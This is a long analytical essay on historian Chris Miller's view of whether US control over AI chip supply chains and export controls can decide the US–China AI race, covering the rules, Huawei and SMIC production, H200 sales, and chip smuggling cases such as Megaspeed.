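# Chris Miller on whether control of chips can decide the US–China AI race

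## What Miller argues, and the chips and rules it rests on

Chris Miller is a historian at Tufts University's Fletcher School and a nonresident fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington. His book *Chip War* (2022) is a history of the semiconductor industry and of the governments that have fought over it. It came out a few days before the United States imposed broad limits on the chips China could buy, and Miller has been explaining those limits to journalists, podcast audiences and Congress since.

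Miller asks whether limiting China's access to chips helps the United States stay ahead in artificial intelligence. Training an AI model takes an enormous number of calculations, and using the finished model, known as inference, takes more each time. The computing power needed for both is called compute. Most of it comes from AI chips, processors built for this work, of which Nvidia's are the best known. Miller holds that the supply of these chips runs through a few chokepoints, steps that so few companies can perform that whoever controls them can cut others off. Nearly all of those companies are in the United States or allied countries, which lets governments there constrain China through export controls, rules that forbid certain sales abroad or require a licence for them.

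Miller makes his case most fully in *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*, an article he wrote for AI Frontiers in July 2025 to judge what the controls had achieved.

### From design to finished chip

An AI chip starts as a design. The American companies Nvidia and AMD design their own chips but leave the manufacturing to others. Their engineers depend on specialised design software, and *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the export rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, names Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA as the market leaders. Nvidia is also protected by CUDA, the programming interface for its chips. In Noahpinion's *Chris Miller, historian and author of "Chip War"*, a 2023 interview with the economics blogger Noah Smith, Miller said that CUDA is what really sets Nvidia apart, because everyone in the industry knows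 it and the company spent years and billions of dollars on it. Still, design is probably the easiest step for China to take over. The Chinese company Huawei already designs its own AI chips, the Ascend line, but has trouble getting them made.

Chip manufacturing depends on lithography, which uses light to print circuits onto a silicon disc. The older method uses deep ultraviolet light (DUV). The newer one uses extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) and prints finer patterns. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines, which cost over $100 million each. Miller told Smith that ASML needed three decades to develop them, working closely with the chipmakers that would use them. Anyone copying the machines would have to reproduce parts such as the smoothest mirrors ever made, and then get hundreds of thousands of components to work together reliably. Miller thinks reliability is the harder problem.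 If each part failed only once a year, a machine with 100,000 parts would break down about every five minutes.

China would also struggle to buy the machines secretly. ASML makes a few dozen advanced machines a year for a handful of customers, shipping each one takes several aircraft, and ASML staff must be on site to keep it running. Miller put the chance of getting one through a third country at close to zero. Besides lithography machines, chip factories need tools that deposit thin films, etch them away and measure the result. American firms such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are among the leading makers of these tools. Miller judged China to be behind in all of these technologies, often far behind.

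Foundries run the machines and manufacture chips that other companies have designed. They measure their progress in process nodes, which are generations of manufacturing named in nanometres, with smaller numbers for more advanced generations. CSIS's *Semiconductors and Geopolitics with Chip War Author Dr. Chris Miller*, the summary of a 2023 podcast, reports Miller's view that only three companies could make cutting-edge chips: TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. He told Smith that he estimates tools make up about 70 per cent of the cost of a leading factory, and tools cost the same everywhere. Money alone therefore doesn't get a newcomer very far if toolmakers aren't allowed to sell to it. China's leading foundry, SMIC, has had to keep using DUV.

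A fast processor is of little use if data reaches it slowly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) speeds up the transfer by stacking layers of memory and placing the stack beside the processor. According to CSIS's guide to the rules, HBM moves 3.35 terabytes a second, more than 130 times the 25 gigabytes of traditional memory. Memory speed matters most in inference. In 2023 SK Hynix of South Korea had 53 per cent of the HBM market, Samsung 38 per cent and the American firm Micron 9 per cent.

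In the last step, packaging, a factory mounts the processor and its memory stacks on a common base so that they work as one unit. TSMC does most of this work for Nvidia. A packaging fault can waste both a good processor and good memory, so the yield, the share of units that work, matters a great deal. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, named packaging yield among Huawei's difficulties in *EMERGENCY POD*, an August 2025 ChinaTalk podcast episode with Miller and host Jordan Schneider.

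Miller said in a lecture at Carnegie Mellon University that no country can make even a moderately advanced chip on its own (Regan 2026, *Chips and Chokepoints*). The United States has the largest share of the industry but still relies on Europe, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and, for some parts of the supply chain, China. Washington's ability to cut China off therefore depends largely on persuading or compelling its allies.

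### The American rules since 2022

The US government first used that power before the AI boom. From 2018 it pressed the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling an EUV machine to SMIC, which would otherwise have received its first one in 2019. Its broad aim then was to keep Chinese technology behind.

In October 2022 the Commerce Department issued rules aimed specifically at AI. Officials had noticed the "scaling laws", which describe how models tend to improve as developers train them with more compute. The rules covered advanced chips, design software, and manufacturing equipment and its components. Japan and the Netherlands soon adopted similar limits on manufacturing equipment.

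The rule on chips had a gap because it covered a processor only if it met two thresholds, one for processing power and one for the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips, set at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its flagship H100 with the link speed cut to 300, and the A800, with 400. Both were legal to sell in China and still useful for AI. In October 2023 the government dropped the link-speed test and added one for performance density, which is processing power divided by the area of the chip. The change covered chips scoring as little as 1,600 on the government's index of processing power, down from 4,800. The government also extended licensing to 43 more countries to stop resale through them. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned Nvidia that if it redesigned a chip around the new line, "I'm going to control it the very next day."

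The 2023 rule set no limit on memory speed, and Nvidia built another chip for China, the H20, with slow processing and very fast memory. The next big revision, in December 2024, banned sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) itself to China, from the HBM2E generation upwards, and brought more foreign-made chipmaking equipment under American rules.

The US then both tightened and loosened its controls. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips, but in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025, then allowed them again in August in exchange for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December it agreed to sales of the H200, a stronger chip. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, attributes the retreat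 to fear of China's own export controls on rare earths.

The latest rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, tightens the controls. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains that exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to provide large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China. The rule also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, but it leaves the H200 licences in place. Miller told Smith in 2023 that export controls are "inevitably a game of whac-a-mole", and events since then have proved him right.

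### The argument, link by link

Miller told ChinaTalk that the lesson of the past five years, and of the past fifty, is that "if you want advanced AI, you need lots of advanced computing", and that only a few companies produce the chips. He argued that advanced technology has mattered in past contests between great powers and will probably matter in this one, so it matters who leads in AI. The policy question is then how to use control of the chips to influence who leads.

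The need for compute is the best supported part of Miller's argument. *AI Compute 101* (Welch and Schneider, 2023) records an earlier conversation in which Miller asked most of the questions and Heim answered them. Heim described data, algorithms and compute as the inputs to AI. He called compute necessary but would not say that it was the most important. He said that the compute used to train leading systems had doubled about every six months for a decade, while chips had doubled in power about every two years. At those rates, compute use rises 16-fold in two years, while general-purpose chips become only twice as powerful. Specialised designs covered some of the difference, but developers also had to buy many more chips, and a country that cannot buy them is at a disadvantage. Miller's own evidence is mostly that American and Chinese firms are spending heavily on data centres, which he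 takes as a sign that they all expect the quantity of compute to matter.

There is more dispute over whether restricting access is the right use of the chokepoints. Miller set out two strategies on ChinaTalk without choosing between them. Washington can deny China compute to hold back its AI firms, or it can sell to China to make it dependent on American technology, the result Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, hoped for. Miller asked how dependent China would allow itself to become, and whether anyone could use that dependence later. He also pointed out that each policy helps some companies and hurts others. A ban on selling lithography machines to China hurts ASML but reduces the Chinese competition TSMC faces. Selling AI chips to China helps Nvidia but hurts American AI companies, which then face stronger rivals.

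To the usual objection that controls push China into making its own chips, Miller replies by pointing out that China's leaders had made self-sufficiency their goal by 2014 at the latest, years before the controls, and were already spending billions of dollars a year on it. In the interview with Smith, he allowed that the controls might lead Beijing to pursue that goal more effectively, but said that nobody had explained how. His reply refutes the claim that the controls created the ambition, but it is weaker against the claim that they gave Chinese companies, which had been happy to buy from Nvidia, their own reason to share it. Miller himself pressed Heim on this point on ChinaTalk, and Heim replied that those companies were already buying Huawei's chips as a hedge against being cut off.

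The last step in Miller's argument is that leadership in AI brings political influence. If the United States or third countries came to depend on Chinese AI providers, he said, it would mean "less political influence for the US, a weaker US, and a stronger China." He compared this to a world in which everyone used Huawei phones and relied on Alibaba's cloud. *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Miller, 2025), his testimony to a Senate subcommittee that December, adds that data centres will themselves become a chokepoint as the world comes to rely on them. Influence therefore depends on how widely other countries adopt a nation's AI, which good chips only partly determine.

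### Miller's three tests

In AI Frontiers, Miller judged the controls by three measures: China's ability to make chips, the quality of its AI models, and its share of the market for AI infrastructure, meaning the chips and servers inside data centres. He concluded that the controls had badly slowed Chinese chipmaking and kept Chinese hardware almost entirely out of foreign data centres, but had not seriously slowed the improvement of Chinese models.

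He compared China's position in chipmaking with the one it might have reached without controls. SMIC would have had an EUV machine in 2019 and probably many more later, and the Chinese government would probably have invested more. SMIC might then have outgrown Samsung and Intel as a producer of advanced AI chips, and Western firms, expecting lower profits, would have invested less. Instead, China was a marginal producer in 2025. The blocked sale of the 2019 machine is documented, but each later step in this scenario is less certain. Samsung and Intel both own EUV machines and still trail TSMC, so the machines alone would not have guaranteed SMIC second place.

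Miller used benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability, to compare Chinese and American models and found no significant gap. He thought the controls might be hurting Chinese companies more in serving models to large numbers of users, and mentioned that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had restricted access to its service. But he also cited reports that up to 80 per cent of China's AI chips were unused, which is hard to explain by a shortage alone.

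Miller measured Chinese chipmaking against what China would have done without the controls, but he measured Chinese models against what American companies had done. This makes the controls look weaker than they may have been, because Chinese models could match American ones and still be worse than they would have been with free access to chips. Miller seems to believe something like this. According to Regan, he suggested at Carnegie Mellon that China might already have become a global leader in AI if not for the controls.

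The evidence on infrastructure is the most one-sided. In mid-2025 Miller could find only one announced deployment of Huawei's AI chips abroad, of 3,000 chips in Malaysia, and the Malaysian government later retracted the announcement. Huawei could not make enough chips for customers at home, let alone for export. Miller attributes Huawei's limited presence abroad partly to the quality of Nvidia's chips and software, so the controls were not the only cause. Still, this result bears most directly on political influence because it concerns which technology other countries build on.

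### How strong a claim this is

People who cite Miller often conflate three claims, each stronger than the last: that chips matter to AI, that control of the chips gives the United States a lead, and that this lead will last or will decide the race.

Miller consistently argues, with little reservation, that chips matter. He also says the US leads, though mainly in hardware. The closing heading in AI Frontiers refers to a commanding lead "in AI", but the text beneath it describes a commanding position in AI hardware, and a few paragraphs earlier Miller judges the two countries' models to be about level. In the Senate, he again described the commanding lead as one in computing power.

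Miller is much more careful about whether the lead will last. The standfirst of the July 2025 article calls it "uncertain if the impact of these controls will persist", and the article explains why. China might expand its own production or smuggle in enough chips. Developers might keep shifting effort from ever larger training runs to models that do more computation at inference, in which case Chinese firms could keep building excellent models but struggle to deploy them. The economic gains from AI might also come mainly from specialised products that need less compute, which would suit China better. Five months later, Miller told the Senate that the United States and its partners were likely to keep "a dramatic lead in computing power over the next several years", but he listed four risks to that forecast.

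Miller does not say that chokepoints alone will decide the race in any of the articles, testimony, lectures or interviews considered here. He comes closest in AI Frontiers, where he says that control of the hardware gives Washington "outsized leverage" over a technology that will define the future. The stronger claim that whoever controls chips controls the future of military and economic power comes from the introduction to *Chip Wars Revisited*, a German Marshall Fund podcast on which he was the guest. In the Senate, he named three inputs to AI leadership (computing power, electrical power and brain power) and said that China was ahead in electricity.

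He also told the senators that he was sceptical of an "AGI threshold", the sudden leap in technology that would most easily make a temporary lead decisive. He expected AI to change the economy sector by sector over many years. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study of American policy, describes an opposing camp that includes the AI company Anthropic and expects AI systems to begin building their own successors before long. If that gave the front-runner a permanent advantage, a few years' lead in compute would be enough to decide the race. On Miller's gradual view, the lead has to hold for as long as AI is spreading through the economy, and he is least sure about whether it can last that long.

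In Rhodium Group's scenarios, American compute in 2030 would be 17 times what Chinese firms can use if enforcement is tight and Chinese chip production grows weakly, but only three times if Washington sells China access and Chinese production grows well. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, concludes that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and recommends pairing them with investment in American innovation. Little in Miller's texts contradicts Wessner's view.

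### How his view has moved since the book

In 2023 Miller said the controls were meant to delay China. He expected China to fall further behind the leading chipmakers unless it produced a company that could compete with them, and he advised against major new restrictions. He told Smith that American policy was in a "sweet spot" because the controls were probably limiting China's progress while China still thought it best to spend many billions of dollars a year on American chips, which helped pay for American research.

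That balance had broken down by December 2025, when China was banning foreign chips from some of its data centres and Washington was debating whether to loosen the rules. Miller opposed loosening them. He told the Senate that large-scale sales of advanced chips would undermine the American lead. When the H200 decision came a week later, Miller (2025), in *Chris Miller: Trump's Nvidia Chip Decision Lands Hard*, promoted an article whose headline described such sales as a risk to national security and to the American AI industry. He had also grown less confident about enforcement, writing in AI Frontiers that it had been much less effective than most observers expected.

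Miller has also come to give talent a larger place in his argument. He already favoured visas for Chinese chip engineers in 2023, but by the end of 2025 he was treating talent, along with chips, as a condition of American leadership. He told the Senate, citing a 2023 estimate, that 47 per cent of the world's leading AI researchers were Chinese but only 28 per cent worked in China, while the United States employed 42 per cent. He warned that this American advantage was shrinking as more Chinese researchers stayed at home. At Carnegie Mellon in February 2026 he said that China might be leading without the controls, perhaps his largest claim for them, and then called the movement of talent from China to America the "greatest loss for China and greatest win for the US".

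## Whether China can replace American chips

Critics of the controls argue that they strengthen the Chinese companies Washington most wants to hold back. Chinese AI developers preferred Nvidia's chips and would have kept buying them, but the United States cut them off and so, they argue, gave Huawei a home market without its strongest competitor. Each sale helps fund Huawei's next design and gives SMIC more manufacturing practice, and engineers who have to use Huawei's software help find its faults. If China could buy American chips freely, that money would fund Nvidia's research instead, and Chinese engineers would keep writing their programs for CUDA.

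Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has made this case for years. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes him telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". Nvidia has an obvious interest in selling to China, but officials have made the same argument, above all David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI. Miller (2025) writes in the Washington Post article *Trump's Nvidia decision puts spotlight on fight over chip exports* that Sacks and his colleagues wanted to sell as many chips as possible, to keep Chinese customers "addicted" to American hardware and slow Huawei's progress.

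Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, attacked the whole policy in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* in November 2026. He holds that the United States won its lead in digital technology by competing in open markets, and that controls on chokepoints can work only if the government keeps extending them to more of the digital economy. He also argues that cutting off willing customers only helps China become self-sufficient, since Beijing launched a $47 billion semiconductor fund in May 2024 and is steering its companies away from Nvidia. Mueller compares the controls to American limits on cryptography in the 1990s, which the government gave up after businesses and civil society revolted. The comparison is weak because anyone can copy cryptographic software, while nobody has yet copied an EUV machine. His evidence about Beijing also creates a problem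 for Sacks, because a government that already discourages purchases from Nvidia is unlikely to let its companies depend on Nvidia for long.

### How dependent China would become

Miller has asked how dependent on American chips China would allow itself to become. On ChinaTalk he also asked whether AI chips create the same dependence as EUV machines, which a country might need a decade to replace. Heim thought they didn't. Leaving CUDA is painful, he said, but a company only has to do it once, and American companies such as Google have already moved to other chips. He added that Volkswagen's sales in China hadn't stopped the rise of the Chinese carmaker BYD.

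Miller made no forecast, but he offered three possible explanations for why Chinese agencies and state media began warning against the H20 within weeks of Washington's decision to allow it again. He suggested that the security services might fear the chips could report their location, that Huawei's supporters might want to protect its sales, or that Beijing might be pressing Nvidia to lobby harder in Washington. He thought all three could be true at once, and said Nvidia would be in an unattractive position if it won American approval but not Chinese approval.

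### Which American companies gain

Miller observes that every control hurts some companies and helps others, which is a reason to doubt that what is good for Nvidia is good for American technology. The companies that gain are one step further along the supply chain from those that lose. Chipmakers gain when toolmakers lose Chinese sales, and cloud companies and AI developers gain when chip designers lose them.

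The H20 decision of August 2025 moved the line between these levels. Miller described the new policy as "sell the GPUs but keep the controls on the chip-making tools" (GPUs are the type of processor Nvidia makes). Trump called the H20 obsolete. Heim disagreed, because the chip was very good at inference, or running trained models. It had only about a seventh of the H100's processing power, but its memory moved four terabytes a second, faster than the H100's. Huawei's Ascend 910C moved 3.2 terabytes a second, using memory that Huawei could no longer legally buy. The H20 therefore gave Chinese cloud companies something Huawei couldn't supply, and it helped them most in running models for customers, where they compete with Amazon and Microsoft.

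The H200 is also useful for training, so its sale to China mattered more to American cloud companies and AI developers. Miller wrote in the Post that hardly any companies had publicly supported earlier controls, even when they stood to gain, but that Microsoft and Amazon backed the Gain AI Act, which would have given Congress 30 days' notice of any sale of high-end AI chips to China and the right to block it. The White House lobbied successfully against the act. Trump pointed out that the government would collect 25 per cent on each sale. Miller replied that cloud companies often earn higher margins than that on AI services, so American industry could lose more from stronger Chinese cloud companies than the government gains from the fee.

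That calculation is most convincing in countries where American and Chinese cloud companies compete for the same customers. It also partly supports Mueller's complaint that big American companies back the controls to gain protection from foreign rivals. Miller describes similar lobbying, but he thinks the companies recognise a real threat to their business.

Whether Nvidia's sales to China would weaken Huawei depends on whether Huawei is short of customers or chips. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, Nvidia's sales add to China's total compute and take little from Huawei, at least at first. Nvidia would take customers from Huawei if Huawei had chips to spare. In the longer run, Huawei's software would suffer if fewer people used it, as Heim conceded.

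### What happened when Washington allowed sales

On January 15, 2026, the Commerce Department began reviewing licence applications for the H200 and AMD's MI325X case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Crosley (2026) estimates in *The H200 Paradox* that the change increased permitted computing power 13-fold. The House Foreign Affairs Committee responded six days later by voting 42 to 2 for a bill that would let Congress veto future licences. Washington caused part of the delay that followed because, according to Crosley, the State Department held up 400,000 chips that the Commerce Department had approved.

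In late February, a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export controls, testified that there had still been only "minimal exports" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026).

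By then Beijing was rationing the chips. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story, cites a July report that Chinese officials would let companies buy a limited number of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but wanted them to favour Chinese processors for inference. The first deliveries under Chinese import licences arrived in August. By early November several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 chips, and about 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval.

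Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, then announced on November 17 that the company had stopped shipping US-approved AI chips to China. She didn't give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Huang had stepped down five days before the announcement and returned on November 23, as Xinhua reported in *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026).

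Washington had licensed far more chips than China received. Companies sought permission to send 3.4 million chips to China, and the Commerce Department approved 879,868 from Nvidia and AMD, according to records released by the House committee on November 19 and reported in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The records do not show how many arrived.

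Nvidia's revenue provides a rough check. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. Reuters reported that an eight-chip H200 server cost about 6 million yuan in China at the end of October, three times the price a year before. The earlier price works out to about $35,000 per chip, including the server. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy just under 70,000 chips, or perhaps 100,000 if Nvidia charged less for the chips alone. This fits the reports of 10,000 chips per company, so tens of thousands of chips probably reached the mainland. It is much harder to reconcile with 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, a figure from two unnamed people, unless Nvidia hadn't yet recorded most of those sales.

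The dependence that Sacks hoped for didn't develop, mainly because Beijing decides how dependent its companies become, as Miller had pointed out. But Beijing's decision to reserve inference for Chinese processors suggests that it sees Nvidia's chips as a threat to Huawei, which supports part of the case for selling them.

Chinese companies still want American chips. Besides paying triple for H200 servers, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million units of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that the rules allow. Those orders are worth more than $35 billion at list price. All this suggests that Huawei's sales are limited more by its supply of chips than by demand for them.

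### How SMIC manages without EUV

SMIC makes its most advanced chips by multi-patterning, which splits each of the densest patterns across two, three or four exposures. It does this because a DUV machine prints with light of a 193-nanometre wavelength, against 13.5 nanometres for EUV, and can't print the finest patterns in one exposure. The best DUV machines, known as immersion tools, sharpen the image by placing purified water between the lens and the wafer, the silicon disc that holds the chips. Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, where Miller is also a fellow, describe multi-patterning in *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) and note that SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips in 2022 without owning an EUV machine.

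The extra exposures take time. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese factories need one and a half to two times as many machine hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. The extra exposures also lower the yield, because each one has to line up with the earlier ones and may introduce a defect. These losses compound, so if each critical exposure spoiled 5 per cent of the chips, 12 exposures would leave 54 per cent working and 24 would leave 29 per cent. The problem is worse for large AI chips than for small phone chips, because a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect.

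SMIC is now developing a 5-nanometre process that extends the same method. Fedasiuk and Torres cite estimates that it costs 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's equivalent, with yields as low as 20 per cent. SMIC would avoid many of these problems if it had a Chinese EUV machine, but they write that no Chinese company can match ASML's machines. China has made more progress with older immersion machines. SMIC has been testing a Chinese-built one, designed for 28-nanometre chips, to produce 7-nanometre chips and possibly 5-nanometre ones.

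SMIC has found a way to work without EUV machines, but for now its method still depends on other machines from the Dutch company ASML. Chinese buyers accounted for 70 per cent of ASML's sales of immersion tools in 2024. These tools need specialised maintenance about every six months, often by ASML's own staff. Fedasiuk and Torres want the United States and its allies to restrict this servicing as well as new sales.

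Huawei also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for its processors, and without enough of it, a rise in SMIC's output of processors does Huawei little good. In AI Frontiers, Miller wrote that Huawei bought or smuggled most of its HBM from abroad. CXMT, China's leading memory maker, faces weaker restrictions than SMIC but can't buy EUV machines or some other advanced tools. In August 2025 Heim pointed to reports that China had begun trial production of HBM3. Nvidia was already using the next version, HBM3E, and preparing for HBM4. Heim said that if he were running China, he would ask Washington for HBM before H20s, because HBM would improve the chips China makes for itself.

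### Quality and quantity

A country's total compute depends on how good its chips are and how many it has. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, compared China and the United States on both in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, from autumn 2025.

He first compared the quality of the chips. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, packages two older processors together and on paper comes close to the H100, which Nvidia had released three years earlier. Nvidia's best chip was by then about four times as powerful as the H100. Huawei planned at least one chip for 2026 that was weaker than the 910C, and nothing stronger until the end of 2027. Nvidia expected to have a chip with 26 times the performance of Huawei's by then. McGuire's explanation is that Huawei is probably stuck at 7 nanometres and can't gain much by packing in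 more transistors. Huawei tries to compensate by linking many chips into large systems. McGuire was willing to assume that linking the chips loses no performance, but he doubted that Huawei could make enough of them for many such systems.

Published figures for quantity vary widely, partly because they count different things.

| Year | Producer | Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
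| 2025 | Huawei | 200,000 | AI chips, according to Lutnick | AI Frontiers |
| 2025 | Huawei | 800,000 | Reported shipments of Ascend-class chips | American Enterprise Institute |
| 2025 | American companies | About 10 million | AI chips, according to Heim | ChinaTalk |
| 2026 | Huawei | 600,000 | Forecast of Ascend chips, cited by McGuire | ChinaTalk |
| 2026 | Huawei | 1.6 million | Target for processor dies | American Enterprise Institute |
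| 2027 | Nvidia | 7–8 million | McGuire's projection | ChinaTalk |

The two figures for Huawei in 2025 conflict less than they seem to. Most of the 800,000 chips contained processors that TSMC had made before it stopped supplying them, so SMIC's own output may have been close to Lutnick's number. The 2026 target is in dies, the individual pieces of silicon. A chip like the 910C needs two, so 1.6 million dies would make at most 800,000 chips, and fewer after packaging losses. SMIC also has to make more of the dies as the stock from TSMC runs out. Both figures for 2026 are expectations, and actual output may fall short.

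Fedasiuk and Torres are more worried about what China's machines could produce. They estimate that Chinese companies bought about 90 suitable immersion tools in 2024 alone, each capable of up to 2.4 million exposures a year. A 7-nanometre chip takes more than 80 lithography steps, and SMIC must perform about a dozen of them two to four times, for a total of roughly 90 to 115 exposures per wafer. If the 90 machines did all this work without stopping, they could process about 2 million wafers a year. Fedasiuk and Torres say several million, which would be possible if other machines printed the coarser layers.

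McGuire estimated that, at the performance gap he expected in 2027, Huawei would have to make about 200 million chips to match Nvidia. He calculated that this would take 11 million wafers if 30 per cent of the processors worked and three quarters of those survived packaging, assumptions he called generous. TSMC makes 17 million wafers a year for all its customers.

The two estimates are compatible. China seems to have enough lithography machines to increase Huawei's output several times if yields and memory supplies improve, but far too few to match Nvidia. Fedasiuk and Torres themselves put China's current production at 1 to 2 per cent of the capacity of the American-led industry. McGuire's figure of 200 million is rough, since he assumed both companies would make only their best chips, which he admitted was probably inaccurate. But even if it is five times too high, Huawei would need 40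 million chips, or 50 times the most it could get from its 2026 target.

China could make some more AI chips quickly. SMIC uses much of its 7-nanometre capacity for smartphone chips, which McGuire put at more than 50 million a year. Miller told ChinaTalk that a government which believed it was in a race for AGI wouldn't use the capacity this way. If Beijing came to believe it was in such a race, SMIC could switch production to AI chips without buying more machines, though the supply of HBM would still limit how many Huawei could finish.

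In July 2025, Miller judged that China's capacity to make AI chips was far behind the West's and unlikely to catch up. He expected Chinese production to grow over the next few years, but TSMC's to grow too. How the gap changed would depend on how well Chinese companies coped with second-best equipment, whether Washington tightened or loosened the controls, and how fast Western technology advanced. The figures for 2026 give little reason to revise that judgement.

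### Chips for export

The same shortage is the basis for Miller's point that China can't export AI infrastructure as long as Huawei can't supply its customers at home. McGuire likewise argued that China would have to meet domestic demand before it could compete abroad.

This limits exports of Chinese hardware, but Chinese cloud companies can also use American chips to expand abroad. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that each company's American-licensed allowance is thought to be up to 100,000 H200s, most of which have to stay outside the mainland. Beijing can then keep most of the home market for Huawei while companies such as ByteDance and Tencent use Nvidia's chips in other countries. American cloud companies would face the foreign competition Miller warned about in the Post, even if Huawei exported nothing.

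## Whether restricted chips reach China anyway

The comparison between Huawei and Nvidia assumes that China goes without the chips Washington refuses to sell. If Chinese companies can get them some other way, control of the supply chain gives the United States a much smaller lead. Chinese companies have three main ways around the controls. Traders buy finished chips in other countries and smuggle them into China. Chinese chip designers use other companies as cover to get foreign foundries to make their chips. Chinese AI developers also rent computing power in data centres abroad, which is often legal.

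### Smuggled chips

In the largest American prosecution, the Justice Department charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro in March 2026 with smuggling AI servers to China. Prosecutors accuse Supermicro staff of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, which allegedly passed most of them on. The research group Epoch AI, in *Diversion and resale* (2026), estimates that these servers held about 80,000 chips, but the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth of the servers in China. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that the buyer was OBON, a Bangkok firm. The servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. This evidence is circumstantial, but it makes it hard to believe that OBON was running the servers itself.

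Admitted smuggling is much smaller in scale. A plea deal in the case of the company Hao Global covers 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China. In Singapore, the head of Aperia, an early Nvidia cloud partner, has pleaded not guilty to running a smuggling operation that Epoch AI estimates involved about 10,000 chips.

Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways, measuring it in H100-equivalents (one is the processing power of a single H100 chip). It first added up the public allegations, which came to almost 300,000 by the end of 2025, then subtracted an amount for false or exaggerated ones and added an amount for undetected smuggling. This gave a median of 530,000. It then multiplied the number of vendors in China's grey market by what each was likely to sell, which gave 700,000. The combined median is 660,000, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

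The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that journalists and officials find about a quarter of all chip smuggling, but allows for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. It based this estimate partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be a poor guide to chip smuggling.

Other estimates are somewhat lower. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) put the 2024 figure at about 140,000 chips, or 10 per cent of the training compute China acquired that year. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* combines that figure with a simulation for 2025 and reaches 452,000 H100-equivalents. News of the Supermicro case alone raised the simulation's median from 240,000 to 312,000. The three estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed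 much of the CNAS method for its vendor count.

Smuggled chips are harder to link to particular AI models. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, a late 2024 interview with him and Miller, Heim offered a simpler explanation for DeepSeek's models than the common claim that they were trained on smuggled chips. DeepSeek had reportedly acquired 20,000 A100s before the controls were tightened, and might also have bought H800s while they were legal. Those chips could account for the models it had released by then, but not for later ones. The evidence about Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, is more specific. According to Grunewald, Chinese financing filings show Moonshot renting banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings.

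### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, had been one of Nvidia's biggest customers in Southeast Asia. On November 17, 2026, the Commerce and Justice departments disclosed that they had begun investigating the company in 2024 and had asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026).

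On November 23 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, a blacklist of buyers who need a licence that officials usually refuse. It cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the department did not find that they had done so. No charges were public by December 1, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

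The smuggling allegation against Megaspeed rests largely on a count of its chips. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, it found about 86,000 and could not locate the other 50,000. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it hasn't published the new count. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited deny having Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling any chips.

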